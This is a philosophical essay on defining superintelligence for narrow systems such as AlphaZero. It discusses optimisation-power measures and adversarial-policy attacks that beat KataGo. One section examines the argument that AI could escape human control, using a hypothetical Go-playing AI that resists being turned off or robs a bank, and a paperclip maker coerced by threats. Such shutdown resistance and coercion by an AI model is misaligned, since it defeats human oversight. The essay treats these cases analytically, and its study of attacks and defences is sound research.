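This makes the definition less exact, because Bostrom's readers have to decide for themselves how to divide up domains, which of them are of interest, and how many exceptions are too many. AlphaZero still doesn't meet the definition, because three board games are nowhere near virtually all domains.

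Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, suggests calling systems like AlphaZero "savants", meaning computing systems that greatly exceed human cognitive performance in only one or a few domains. In his illustration of 20 domains, the superintelligence beats humans in 17 and the savant beats them in two. His examples of savants are a pocket calculator and a program that predicts how proteins fold. Some people say "narrow superintelligence" instead, but he finds that term wordier and thinks it corrupts Bostrom's definition.

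Sotos argues that people using savant software to design microbes are a more pressing danger than a superintelligence. So someone can deny that a narrow system is superintelligent without thinking it is weak or safe.

This might suggest that the dispute is only about which word to use. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) offers criteria for such choices, taken from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap thought that when scientists replace a vague everyday concept with a more exact one, they should judge how satisfactory the replacement is by its similarity to the old concept, its exactness, its usefulness for stating general laws, and its simplicity. He thought it made little sense to ask whether the replacement is right or wrong. Zoologists, for instance, gave up a concept of fish that included whales because a narrower one was more useful to them, even though it departed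 from ordinary speech.

By Carnap's standards, Jebari and Lundborg's notion is simple and, provided we can agree on what an agent desires, fairly exact, but it is less similar to the ordinary concept. Chen thinks "intelligent" should mean the same thing when we compare two AI systems as when we compare two people. When we say that one person is more intelligent than another, we don't usually mean that she is better at getting the few things she happens to want. A departure from ordinary usage could still be worthwhile, as it was with fish, but it would have to make the concept more useful. We can already describe the same systems as "savants" or "superhuman at chess" without changing what "intelligent" means.

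### General and instrumental intelligence

Using one word for both notions can also make a bad argument look good. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think this has happened in the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity. Its first premise is that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control. Its second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They say the first premise requires *general* intelligence, while the second requires *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to whatever goal one has. If so, the premises use "intelligence" in different senses and the conclusion doesn't follow.

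For example, someone might accept that AlphaZero is superintelligent at chess, add that a superintelligence could escape human control, and conclude that AlphaZero could escape human control. Jebari and Lundborg don't argue this way, but their terminology makes this mistake easier to make.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the risk argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so he sees no reason to treat general intelligence as more than instrumental intelligence until someone produces a clear counterexample.

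Müller and Cannon propose ethical reasoning as a counterexample. They imagine a superintelligent AI whose goal is to win at Go. People who worry about AI expect it to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", or to consider robbing a bank to bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also realise that keeping promises is better than breaking them, and go on to question its goal. It seems arbitrary to them to assume the AI would be capable of the first kind of reasoning but not the second.

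Häggström agrees that a superintelligent agent would be able to reflect on its goal. But it could judge another goal only by its present one, so, like Bostrom's paperclip maker, it would normally have reason to keep that goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems instead. The paperclip maker accepts the new goal for the sake of paperclips.

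A similar answer applies to the thought about promises. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then it is false that, other things being equal, keeping a promise is better than breaking it. A more intelligent agent would be less likely to believe this, just as it would be less likely to believe any other falsehood.

Häggström concedes that this could fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would compel it to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold, but he doesn't rule it out. He also admits that his argument is partly circular, since it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal, which is part of what is in dispute.

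Müller and Cannon use "general" differently from the critic. According to Häggström, they quote Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of *instrumental* intelligence, while the critic relies on the same definition to show that intelligence must be general. Both readings make sense because Legg and Hutter's agent is general in that it can succeed at many goals, but their definition doesn't require it to ask whether a goal is worth having. An agent could therefore be superintelligent by their measure and never question the pursuit of reward.

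Häggström claims that all intelligence is instrumental, and Jebari and Lundborg likewise define intelligence by an agent's success at getting what it wants. His examples support generality despite this common ground, because the agents in them have goals that depend on many parts of the world. Banks, promises and off switches can all affect whether his imagined Go player succeeds, so it needs broad abilities to deal with them. AlphaZero has no use for knowledge of any of these, so in its case the requirement of generality has to come from the definition of superintelligence.

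## An agent whose only goal is to do nothing

The critic has another argument against Jebari and Lundborg, one that doesn't rely on anyone else's definition of intelligence. Imagine an agent with a single goal, which is never to take any action. It has no memory, it can't plan or learn, and it has no other mental ability. It still achieves its goal in almost any environment. In steps, the argument is:

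1. On the relative view, an agent is superintelligent with respect to its own goal if it is better than any human at achieving it, whatever else it can or can't do.
2. The do-nothing agent is better than any human at doing nothing, since people eventually have to eat.
3. So the do-nothing agent is superintelligent with respect to doing nothing.
4. An agent with almost no mental abilities isn't superintelligent in any way.
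5. So the relative view misuses the word "superintelligent".

This is a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that derives an absurd conclusion from the view it opposes. The critic makes the same argument more briefly with a rock whose goal is to behave like a rock. The critic objects that, on the relative view, only the lack of a goal disqualifies a rock from being superintelligent, when its lack of a mind should be enough. This objection doesn't assume that rocks have goals.

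### What the example refutes

Jebari and Lundborg say only that an agent with very specialised desires *can* be superintelligent with regard to them. A single such agent would make that true, so the do-nothing agent doesn't refute it. The example does refute the rule behind the claim, that being better than humans at achieving one's own goal is always enough for superintelligence with regard to that goal.

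The do-nothing agent achieves its goal without any intelligence, which shows that success isn't enough for superintelligence. This leaves open whether AlphaZero, which is also successful, has whatever else superintelligence requires. The critic writes that *many* desires can be achieved without planning, memory and the like, which leaves room for desires that can't.

Legg and Hutter describe a different way that a less intelligent agent can succeed where a more intelligent one fails. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note only by saying yes. Any intelligent player will be saying yes by the thirteenth note, but the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means taking the actions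 most likely to succeed given what the agent knows, whether or not they do succeed.

Jebari and Lundborg could exclude the lucky player by requiring reliable success, but this wouldn't exclude the do-nothing agent, which succeeds every time. To count AlphaZero as superintelligent but not the do-nothing agent, they need a condition that only AlphaZero meets. Alternatively, they could accept that both are superintelligent.

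### Accepting the result

On Jebari and Lundborg's definition, calling the agent superintelligent at doing nothing only means that no human is as good at staying idle, which is true. Most definitions have odd cases. Mathematicians count zero as an even number because an exception would make their rules more complicated. Jebari and Lundborg also say that the word "intelligence" has many misleading connotations, so they may be happy with a definition that drops some of them.

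The critic answers that a word without all its connotations stands for a different concept. We can already say that a thing is very good at something, so calling it superintelligent at that adds nothing.

The odd cases are harder to accept if there are many of them. The AI researcher Rohin Shah uses the example of a robot that just twitches. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number according to how much an agent prefers it. Grace (2021), restating Shah's argument, explains that a twitching creature might have a utility function that returns 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does, so that it maximises its utility perfectly. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) applies the point to every object in the universe, since each one perfectly maximises the function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others.

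The rock's goal of behaving like a rock is very close to this function. A rock that rolls downhill or cracks in a frost is still behaving like a rock, so it can't fail at this goal. Similarly, a chess program that loses every game perfectly achieves the goal of making the moves it makes.

Zero is one strange case among infinitely many ordinary even numbers, but if an agent's goals can be anything at all, strange cases are everywhere. Accepting them is harmless only if something limits which goals a thing can have. Jebari and Lundborg set such a limit by counting only the agent's own desires, so this reply depends on whether a rock can have a desire.

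### Can a rock have a desire?

Jebari and Lundborg define a desire as a disposition to do whatever one believes is likely to bring something about. Read literally, this definition implies that a rock desires to behave like a rock. A rock has no beliefs, so there is no action that it believes would help it behave like a rock but fails to take. By the same reasoning, it also desires *not* to behave like a rock, and it desires everything else too.

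They presumably don't intend this, because they also say that acting requires beliefs. But then the do-nothing agent isn't an agent either, because the critic gave it only a goal, so it has no beliefs. Even with beliefs, it could never have a reason to do anything, because any action would make "I never act" false.

Their other test, Dennett's, is whether talk of desires helps us predict the thing. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), an essay on measuring how well a mind steers the world towards what it prefers, makes this test stricter. Knowing what a mind wants and how powerful it is should let someone describe its future more briefly. There should also be no better description that leaves goals out. If a coin always lands heads, we can just say so, without adding that it wants to.

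It matters a lot here whether other descriptions predict the behaviour as well as a goal does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes that a variable, such as an agent's choice of action, is goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict it well by supposing that it is optimising that function. We can predict a rock very well by supposing that it is optimising for stillness, but "it stays still" predicts the rock just as well and is simpler.

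Yudkowsky says it is useful to describe a system as having goals when we can disturb it enough that we can no longer predict its next steps but can still predict where it will end up. AlphaZero meets this condition because an opponent can foresee the result of the game but not the moves. The rock does not, because anyone who pushes it can predict each step at least as easily as the final outcome.

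### Does the thermostat survive?

Jebari and Lundborg say that the thermostat desires only to act on its thermometer's reading. If so, the thermostat, like the coin, does badly on the stricter test, because "it wants to switch on at 25 degrees" predicts nothing more than "it switches on at 25 degrees".

Assuming that a thermostat wants to keep the room comfortable is useful more often than assuming it has the desire Jebari and Lundborg propose instead. Suppose twenty guests arrive and somebody opens a window on a hot day. It is hard to work out when the air conditioning will switch on and off, but someone who thinks the thermostat wants a cool room can still predict that the room will end up at about 25 degrees. Such predictions fail when the sun shines on the thermometer, which is one of the reasons Jebari and Lundborg deny that the thermostat has this desire.

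The critic concludes that desires as unproductive as the thermostat's shouldn't count as desires, because a notion of desire loose enough to include them also lets us attribute desires to rocks. Jebari and Lundborg could accept this and stop attributing desires to the thermostat, since AlphaZero passes Dennett's test whether or not the thermostat does.

They might also look for a test that the thermostat passes and the rock doesn't. A comment on Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) suggests one. Filan's post criticises the idea that a system is optimising a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or behaved at random. A bottle holds far more water with its lid screwed on than it would without the lid, but Filan denies that the lid is optimising anything. It is a rigid object, and whoever designed it wanted the water to stay in.

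The commenter proposes that an optimiser must sense the state of something, have at least two ways to affect it, and connect the sensing to the acting in a way that tends to improve some score. The lid and a rock sense nothing and can each do only one thing. A thermostat senses the temperature, can switch the air conditioning on or off, and connects the two, so it qualifies as an optimiser.

This test is about how a thing works, whereas Dennett's is about how well we can predict it. Filan prefers tests of how things work for another reason. If we can compute what a program will do from its source code, we don't need to mention its goals to predict it. A person with AlphaZero's code and enough patience could calculate every move without thinking about winning, and for that person, by Dennett's rule, AlphaZero would have no desires. Yudkowsky accepts this consequence, and says that a powerful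 enough mind might model human brains as moving parts and not need to mention human goals either.

With a small change, the rock example passes whichever test for desire Jebari and Lundborg choose. The rock could be replaced by a heavy statue on wheels, with a sensor that detects when it has moved and a motor that drives it back to its place. Someone who knows that the statue "wants" to stay where it is can predict where it will end up after a push in any direction, without knowing how the wheels work. The statue also senses something, has several options and connects the two. It is better than any human at staying in one place, yet it has about as much of a mind as a thermostat. Denying that the rock has a desire therefore excludes the rock, but it doesn't save the rule that success at a goal is enough for superintelligence.

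### Requiring the goal to be hard

The problem with the statue seems to be that its goal is too easy. Perhaps an agent counts as superintelligent with respect to a goal only if the goal is hard to achieve. This condition requires an account of what makes a goal hard, which Legg and Hutter give when they discuss an environment where the agent's actions make no difference.

This environment is very complex but still easy. There are many relationships between what the agent does and what it observes, and an agent would be unlikely to predict what it will see next. But the reward is always as high as possible, whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal, including one that does nothing. Leike and Hutter's result about doing nothing was different, because it relied on punishing every other policy.

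Legg and Hutter say that a problem is naturally thought of as difficult if its *simplest good solution* is complex. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity,

difficulty of a goal = the smallest K(π) among the policies π that achieve it well.

Doing nothing is an easy goal however complex the agent's surroundings are, because "always rest" is about as simple as a policy can be. Keeping a statue in place takes a slightly longer program, which measures how far the statue has moved and moves it back by the same amount.

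Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence weights environments by complexity rather than difficulty, because the simple hypotheses they want agents to prefer describe the whole environment, including the parts that don't affect the reward. Easy environments cause no trouble, because one where every policy earns the full reward adds the same amount to every agent's score and doesn't affect the ranking. But someone who judges an agent by a single goal has no other environments to test it in, and so has to ask how hard that goal is.

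Chess is a problem for this account because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. A short program could contain the rules and an instruction to follow every possible line of play to its end, then choose the best move. It would play perfectly, but it would take far too long to finish. By this standard, playing chess perfectly is not much harder than writing down its rules. Legg and Hutter themselves remark that brute-force search can largely replace the mental effort of playing chess. A useful measure of hardness would have to count the time and memory a solution needs, as well as its length.

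### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky's essay takes another approach and measures how small a target an agent has hit. List all the possible outcomes in order of the agent's preference. Count those that are at least as good as the outcome it achieved, divide by the total, and take the logarithm:

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of an agent that gets the second-best outcome out of eight. Two of the eight are at least as good, so its score is −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits. If the outcomes aren't equally likely, the fraction becomes the probability of doing at least that well by default. The score then depends on the *baseline*, which is the set of alternatives we compare the agent's success with and the probability we give to each.

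Suppose the do-nothing agent can either rest or move at each step. Over 20 steps, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, and only one contains no movement. If the baseline treats every sequence as equally likely, the agent scores 20 bits for resting throughout. It gains another bit for each further step it rests, so on this baseline it will eventually overtake any agent whose goal has a fixed number of possible outcomes.

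Several commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* point out the same fault in other cases. One task is to output 10 million bits so that no two neighbouring bits differ. Only two outputs qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. A second task is to output 10 million bits that make a pleasant song when played as a music file. Far more outputs qualify, so success scores fewer bits, even though the task is harder. Another commenter asks whether the principle of least action, which physicists use to calculate the paths of moving bodies, would count as infinitely intelligent, since it always gives exactly the right path.

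The measure can also undervalue an agent. A commenter imagines an AI whose only goal is to stop a certain coin from landing heads on its next toss. Half the outcomes satisfy this goal, so the AI can score only about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and harnesses the energy of a star to keep checking that the coin is gone.

In reply to the example of the repeated bits, Yudkowsky said that the task looks easy because we immediately see a short program that does it. It would be the harder of the two tasks for someone trying outputs at random. He wanted a simple measure as a base for our more complicated sense of what is impressive. He didn't equate that measure with intelligence, which he defines as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Neither the do-nothing agent nor AlphaZero comes close to meeting that definition.

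### Two other baselines

His reply suggests a different baseline, which makes sequences from short programs more likely than sequences that only long programs produce. A program of *n* bits gives its sequence a probability of at least 2^(−*n*). If "always rest" has a 5-bit program, that sequence has a probability of at least 2^(−5), or 1 in 32. The do-nothing agent therefore scores at most 5 bits, whether it runs for 20 steps or a million. The exact figure depends on the reference machine, but the score stops growing on any machine.

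We could instead compare the agent with what would have happened without it. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* allows this, because its default can describe what to expect if nobody acts. Nothing moves when there is no agent in the room, so the probability of no movement is 1. Since −log₂ 1 is 0, the do-nothing agent scores 0 bits however long it rests. This seems right, because the agent has made no difference.

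This baseline gives strange results in other cases. If nothing could move without an agent, then any movement has a probability of 0, and an agent that wants to twitch once and does so gets an infinite score. The baseline also counts effects that nobody was aiming at as optimisation. Filan points out that without his liver he would be dead and his bank balance much lower, but it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance. He considers this a stronger example than the bottle lid, because a liver is too complicated to dismiss as a rigid object of a certain shape.

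The same baseline can also give a capable agent too low a score. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go well, thinking through his moves and choosing those that make him more likely to win. He doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he disappears or starts playing badly. Filan's side would be more likely to win without him, so his play gets a very low score, even though he is obviously trying to win and is fairly good at it.

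A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that finding the right default is more or less the whole problem. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and a sensible default has to reflect this. But whoever chooses such a default has already decided how hard each goal is, which is what we wanted to measure. That seems right about these baselines, which are much less useful for judging how hard a goal is than for working out what follows from that judgement.

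### An agent that stores its answer

The simplicity-weighted baseline handles the do-nothing agent well, but it fails on another trivial agent. Suppose a device stores the results of 1,000 coin tosses, then moves for each head and rests for each tail. Its only goal is to produce this sequence. The sequence almost certainly has no pattern, so no program much shorter than 1,000 bits can produce it, and the device scores about 1,000 bits even though it only reads out a list.

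| Baseline | Rest for 20 steps | Rest for 1,000 steps | Stored random sequence of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence equally likely | 20 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Sequences from shorter programs more likely | at most 5 bits | at most 5 bits | about 1,000 bits |
| What happens with no agent present | 0 bits | 0 bits | infinite |

None of the three baselines gives a low score to both the do-nothing agent and the device. Legg and Hutter's account of difficulty also fails, because the simplest policy that produces the random sequence is about 1,000 bits long. If the rules of chess fit into fewer than about 1,000 bits, that account makes copying out a random list a harder goal than winning at chess with unlimited computing time.

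The device's goal seems trivial because it already contains the answer. Stating the goal means listing all 1,000 results, which leaves nothing to work out. In chess, by contrast, someone can learn what checkmate is in a few minutes and still have no idea how to achieve it against a good player. This suggests comparing the complexity of the policy with the complexity of the goal.

### Subtracting the goal

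A commenter on Filan's Go example makes a related suggestion. We could describe anything as optimising very hard for whatever it happens to do, and the natural way to avoid this is to require that the goals we attribute to it be simple. The commenter credits the mathematical version to the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who calls her measure *goal-directed intelligence*. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g* if there is some utility function U, and some set of expectations ζ about the environment, for which every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

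C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + *g*.

C measures the resources a program needs, combining its length with the time and memory needed to prepare and run it. The times enter as logarithms, so a brute-force search through all strings of *n* bits adds roughly as much to C as storing *n* bits. D(ζ₀‖ζ) measures how complicated the expectations ζ are by comparing them with a standard, simplicity-weighted set ζ₀. *g* is how many more resources it takes to do as well as this policy than to describe its goal and its expectations.

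If we fix the goal and the expectations, Kosoy notes, *g* is essentially Yudkowsky's optimisation power, with policies as the outcomes and cheaper policies more likely. The main change is the subtraction, and it deals with all the trivial agents so far:

- *The do-nothing agent.* "Always rest" costs about 5 bits and achieves the goal perfectly. A goal that rewards resting costs a few bits to describe as well. The difference is close to zero and doesn't grow with time.
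- *The stored sequence.* Producing the sequence costs about 1,000 bits, but so does a goal that rewards only this sequence, and again the difference is close to zero. A simpler goal wouldn't help. If it rewarded every sequence equally, for example, "always rest" would achieve it just as well.
- *The twitching robot and the rock.* A function that returns 1 for whatever they do has to describe what they do, so it costs about as much as their policies.

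Kosoy's measure gives a high score when a goal is simple to state and hard to achieve, and winning at chess seems to fit. C includes running time, which matters for chess. Kosoy first thought that program length alone couldn't work, because the best policy can be described as "the best policy for this goal and these expectations", which takes only a few more bits than describing the goal and expectations. She later found that a version without running time makes sense, but only because in some settings no program can compute the best policy. Chess is finite, so a program can in principle compute the best policy, and AlphaZero would get very little credit from program length alone. It gets more when running time is included, though how much depends on the relative weights that C gives to length, time and memory.

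The choice of reference machine also matters less than it did for universal intelligence. Changing it shifts *g* by a bounded number of bits. This hardly affects large scores, but it makes small ones meaningless, so it doesn't matter whether the do-nothing agent scores 5 or −5.

The definition helps Jebari and Lundborg because it requires only *one* goal and one set of expectations on which the policy does well, so a very specialised agent can score highly. They could say that an agent is superintelligent with respect to a goal if it outperforms every human at it and the goal takes far more to achieve than to describe. This would exclude the rock, the do-nothing agent and the statue, and would probably include AlphaZero. But they would have to give up their original rule, under which success alone was enough.

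The repaired rule still has a gap, because it is based on an agent's policy regardless of how the agent acquired it. Suppose a large number has a short description, but factoring it takes an enormous amount of computing. The goal of printing the factors is then simple to state but hard to achieve. A device in which somebody has stored the factors would get credit for the difficulty of finding them, although it did none of the computing.

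Yudkowsky's measure has the same gap. A commenter imagines telling a village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can now bring about far more of what he wants than Einstein could, through actions that wouldn't occur to Einstein, but nobody would call him the more intelligent of the two. Yudkowsky's essay makes a similar observation about chess, that Deep Blue's programmers had to solve their problem once, while the machine has to find its moves afresh in every game. The device with the stored factors has nothing left to find, but a score based only on the difficulty of the goal doesn't reflect that difference.

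## Whether outperforming humans is enough

The preprint of Jebari and Lundborg's *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* requires only that a machine be "better than any human" at making the world fit its instruction. The device that stores the factors of a large number would pass this test, because it prints them sooner than any person could work them out, even though somebody else found them.

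As the critic points out, the rock still passes this test because people can't stay idle forever. But a patient person can do nothing for five minutes about as well as a rock can. Only because people get hungry within a week, the rock is superintelligent by this test at doing nothing for a week but not at doing nothing for five minutes.

### Comparing machines with people

A pocket calculator easily meets the standard of outperforming humans. It multiplies two ten-digit numbers almost instantly and doesn't make mistakes. A schoolchild with pencil and paper can do the same multiplication, but would need several minutes and might forget to carry a digit. So the calculator's advantage over people is speed and reliability.

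No program can pass this test in noughts and crosses, because neither side can force a win and plenty of people know how to draw every time. A perfect program only draws against those people, so it doesn't outperform them, even though no player could do better. We could let the program pass by counting mistakes over a million games, since any person would eventually slip. But then it would pass because people get tired, which is much the same reason the rock passed.

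These cases suggest that the test measures the gap between human and machine performance, which human weakness can widen as much as machine ability can. The comparison is more informative in chess because people have studied the game for centuries and strong players still make mistakes, which is some evidence that playing well takes a lot of ability. Human failure is much weaker evidence that a task takes ability when people fail because they are hungry, slow or bored.

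### When people improve or use tools

If outperforming humans is enough, a machine can also gain or lose superintelligence without changing. Suppose a museum keeps a working copy of a Go program that could beat everyone in 2016. The program would stop being superintelligent at Go if one player learned to beat it in 2036, and would become superintelligent again if that player died without telling anyone the method.

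Human players improve, partly by learning from machines. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, was given a two-stone head start and won a three-game match against KataGo, the strongest Go program. In The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), the professional player Park Jung-sang said that without ten years of learning, much of it from AI, humans would have struggled even with three stones.

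Jebari and Lundborg could deal with this by adding a date, as in "better than any human in 2016". A building can stop being the tallest in the world without losing any height because being the tallest is a place in a ranking. But Jebari and Lundborg define intelligence as an ability, and the ability of the program in the museum never changed.

Whether an agent outperforms humans also depends on what the humans are allowed to use. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems using things like technology. They say that human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while techne has improved considerably.

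Jebari and Lundborg later define intelligence as the ability to change the world in accordance with one's desires, which sounds more like techne. If they are comparing techne, they should compare AlphaZero with people who have all the tools they can get, including other chess programs. Someone who copies the moves of an equally strong program will play as well as AlphaZero, so AlphaZero is no longer better than *any* human. They add that techne varies more between individuals than intelligence does, so the best-equipped person would be an even harder standard to beat than the best unaided one.

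Jebari and Lundborg presumably mean unaided humans, because otherwise AlphaZero would be a poor example. But banning every tool exaggerates the calculator's advantage, since hardly anyone multiplies ten-digit numbers without at least a pencil. Their test needs a rule about which tools humans may use, and they don't give one.

### How much better?

"Better than any human" doesn't set a minimum margin. A chess program that beat the world champion in 51 of every 100 decisive games, and did better against everyone else, would qualify. Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to *greatly* exceed human performance, and Sotos also applies "greatly" to savants such as the pocket calculator. Jebari and Lundborg also set a higher standard when they describe the machine that other writers fear, whose intelligence far surpasses "that of any human or human organization", whereas AlphaZero only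 has to beat individuals to be "better than any human".

Go offers an unusually clear measure of the margin between players, because the weaker one can start with extra stones on the board. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that Shin's two stones were worth about 18 points. Shin chose two because he thought humans could not beat AI in an even game, but that three stones would give him the advantage.

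Shin lost the first game, resigning when he was 28.8 points behind. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that he won the second by 4.5 points, and he won the third by 11.5. The time limits favoured him. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article, reports that Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns.

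Under these conditions, KataGo's margin over the best human seems to be about two stones. That estimate rests on only three games, though, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of consistently winning with that handicap. The Korea Times reports that some analysts had thought a human might need six stones. Anyone who requires a superintelligence to be *greatly* better than humans has to decide whether two stones is enough, and most tasks have no comparable unit for measuring the margin.

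Requiring a large margin wouldn't exclude the rock in any case. Over a year, no human comes anywhere near it at doing nothing.

Institutions have also chosen different labels for narrow systems. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework uses "superhuman narrow", rather than superintelligence, for exceptional performance at limited tasks. Microsoft applies the word to a single field in its phrase "medical superintelligence", although medicine makes far more varied demands than chess. *What is AI superintelligence?*, an article from the Australian research centre ADM+S, describes a proposal that would also require a superintelligent system to keep generating outputs that count as open-ended from a human point of view. AlphaZero seems unlikely to qualify, because it only produces moves in three board games.

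### How weak players beat KataGo

Experiments on KataGo also cast doubt on an assumption that the objections so far have not addressed, namely that a program with a winning record must at least have mastered its own task.

For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to find weaknesses in the Go program KataGo. These attackers could only place stones or pass, like any player. During training, they could give KataGo's neural network any position and see its output, but they couldn't inspect the numbers inside the network.

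KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained each attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only the attacker's side of the games so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Each attacker started from a random network, which would have learned little from losing almost every game to a strong opponent, so it first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

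The attacker in "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" was meant to beat KataGo but lose to players KataGo could beat. This would show that it was exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo rather than simply being a better Go player.

The first successful attacker got KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer scoring rules that KataGo had trained with, the attacker was ahead at that point. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

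A new attacker trained against the repaired KataGo found a more serious weakness. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and often the estimate collapses only one move before the capture.

Looking further ahead helps KataGo against the attacker, but it still loses most games. Researchers measure its search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before choosing a move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits, yet the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. With 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

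The attacker is bad at Go. Human amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Some researchers had expected very strong players of games like Go to fall into a fairly consistent ranking, in which anyone who beats a stronger player also beats the weaker ones. Calling a program "better than any human" assumes such a ranking.

People can also use the method. Kellin Pelrine, one of Wang's co-authors and a strong amateur, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Playing without computer help on a public server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a head start with which a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone. Shin, the best player in the world, needed a two-stone head start to win with more ordinary play.

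Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Wang and colleagues report that people have used the ring method against several other leading programs. They also describe another group's experiments on a replica of AlphaZero, in which attackers won 90% of their Go games when the replica didn't look ahead and 65% when it used 800 visits. With 800 visits, the replica probably played at least as well as a top-200 professional. But these results are all about Go, so they don't show that AlphaZero has a similar weakness in chess, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

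### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of its practice games started from positions where the ring attack was already under way. This worked well against the original attacker, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 version using only 32 visits. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of its games against the same version with 4,096 visits, and 17.5% with 100,000.

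KataGo's developer had expected something like this. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he explained that the program had mostly learned to handle positions shortly before the capture. It would need more rounds of training to handle earlier positions, and until then an attacker could probably still win by making the capture inevitable many moves in advance.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on newer versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to resist an attacker and training the attacker to beat the improved KataGo.

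In the other, they used a different type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds its picture of the board from small neighbouring areas. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that the rule might fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program on a vision transformer, which doesn't have this local design. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players with 32,768 visits.

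None of the defences held against a newly trained attacker. The results in the table below come from Wang and colleagues, Tseng and colleagues, and *Beyond the Board*, an account of the later experiments. For each row, the researchers trained or retrained the attacker to beat that kind of program.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
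| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, for instance, one new attacker won 81% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. Defending against any one fixed attack also takes fairly little computation. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

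Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring. KataGo's developer pointed out in a discussion of *Beyond the Board* that even the attack on the vision transformer was one. Since changing the network didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause may be self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent that chooses moves exactly as it does.

The newest version of KataGo in these experiments dates from May 2024, so they don't establish how easy a current version would be to trick. Shin's match doesn't either, because, according to newspaper accounts, he won by protecting his territory and winning a fight in the centre of the board, not by trapping a ring.

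### Average and worst-case play

A forum post titled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* concludes from the experiments that strong humans can beat the strongest programs. Others have only qualified the word "superhuman". In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Adam Gleave, who worked on both sets of experiments, says his team now uses "typically superhuman". David Wu, KataGo's developer, calls strong Go programs superhuman on average but not in the worst cases.

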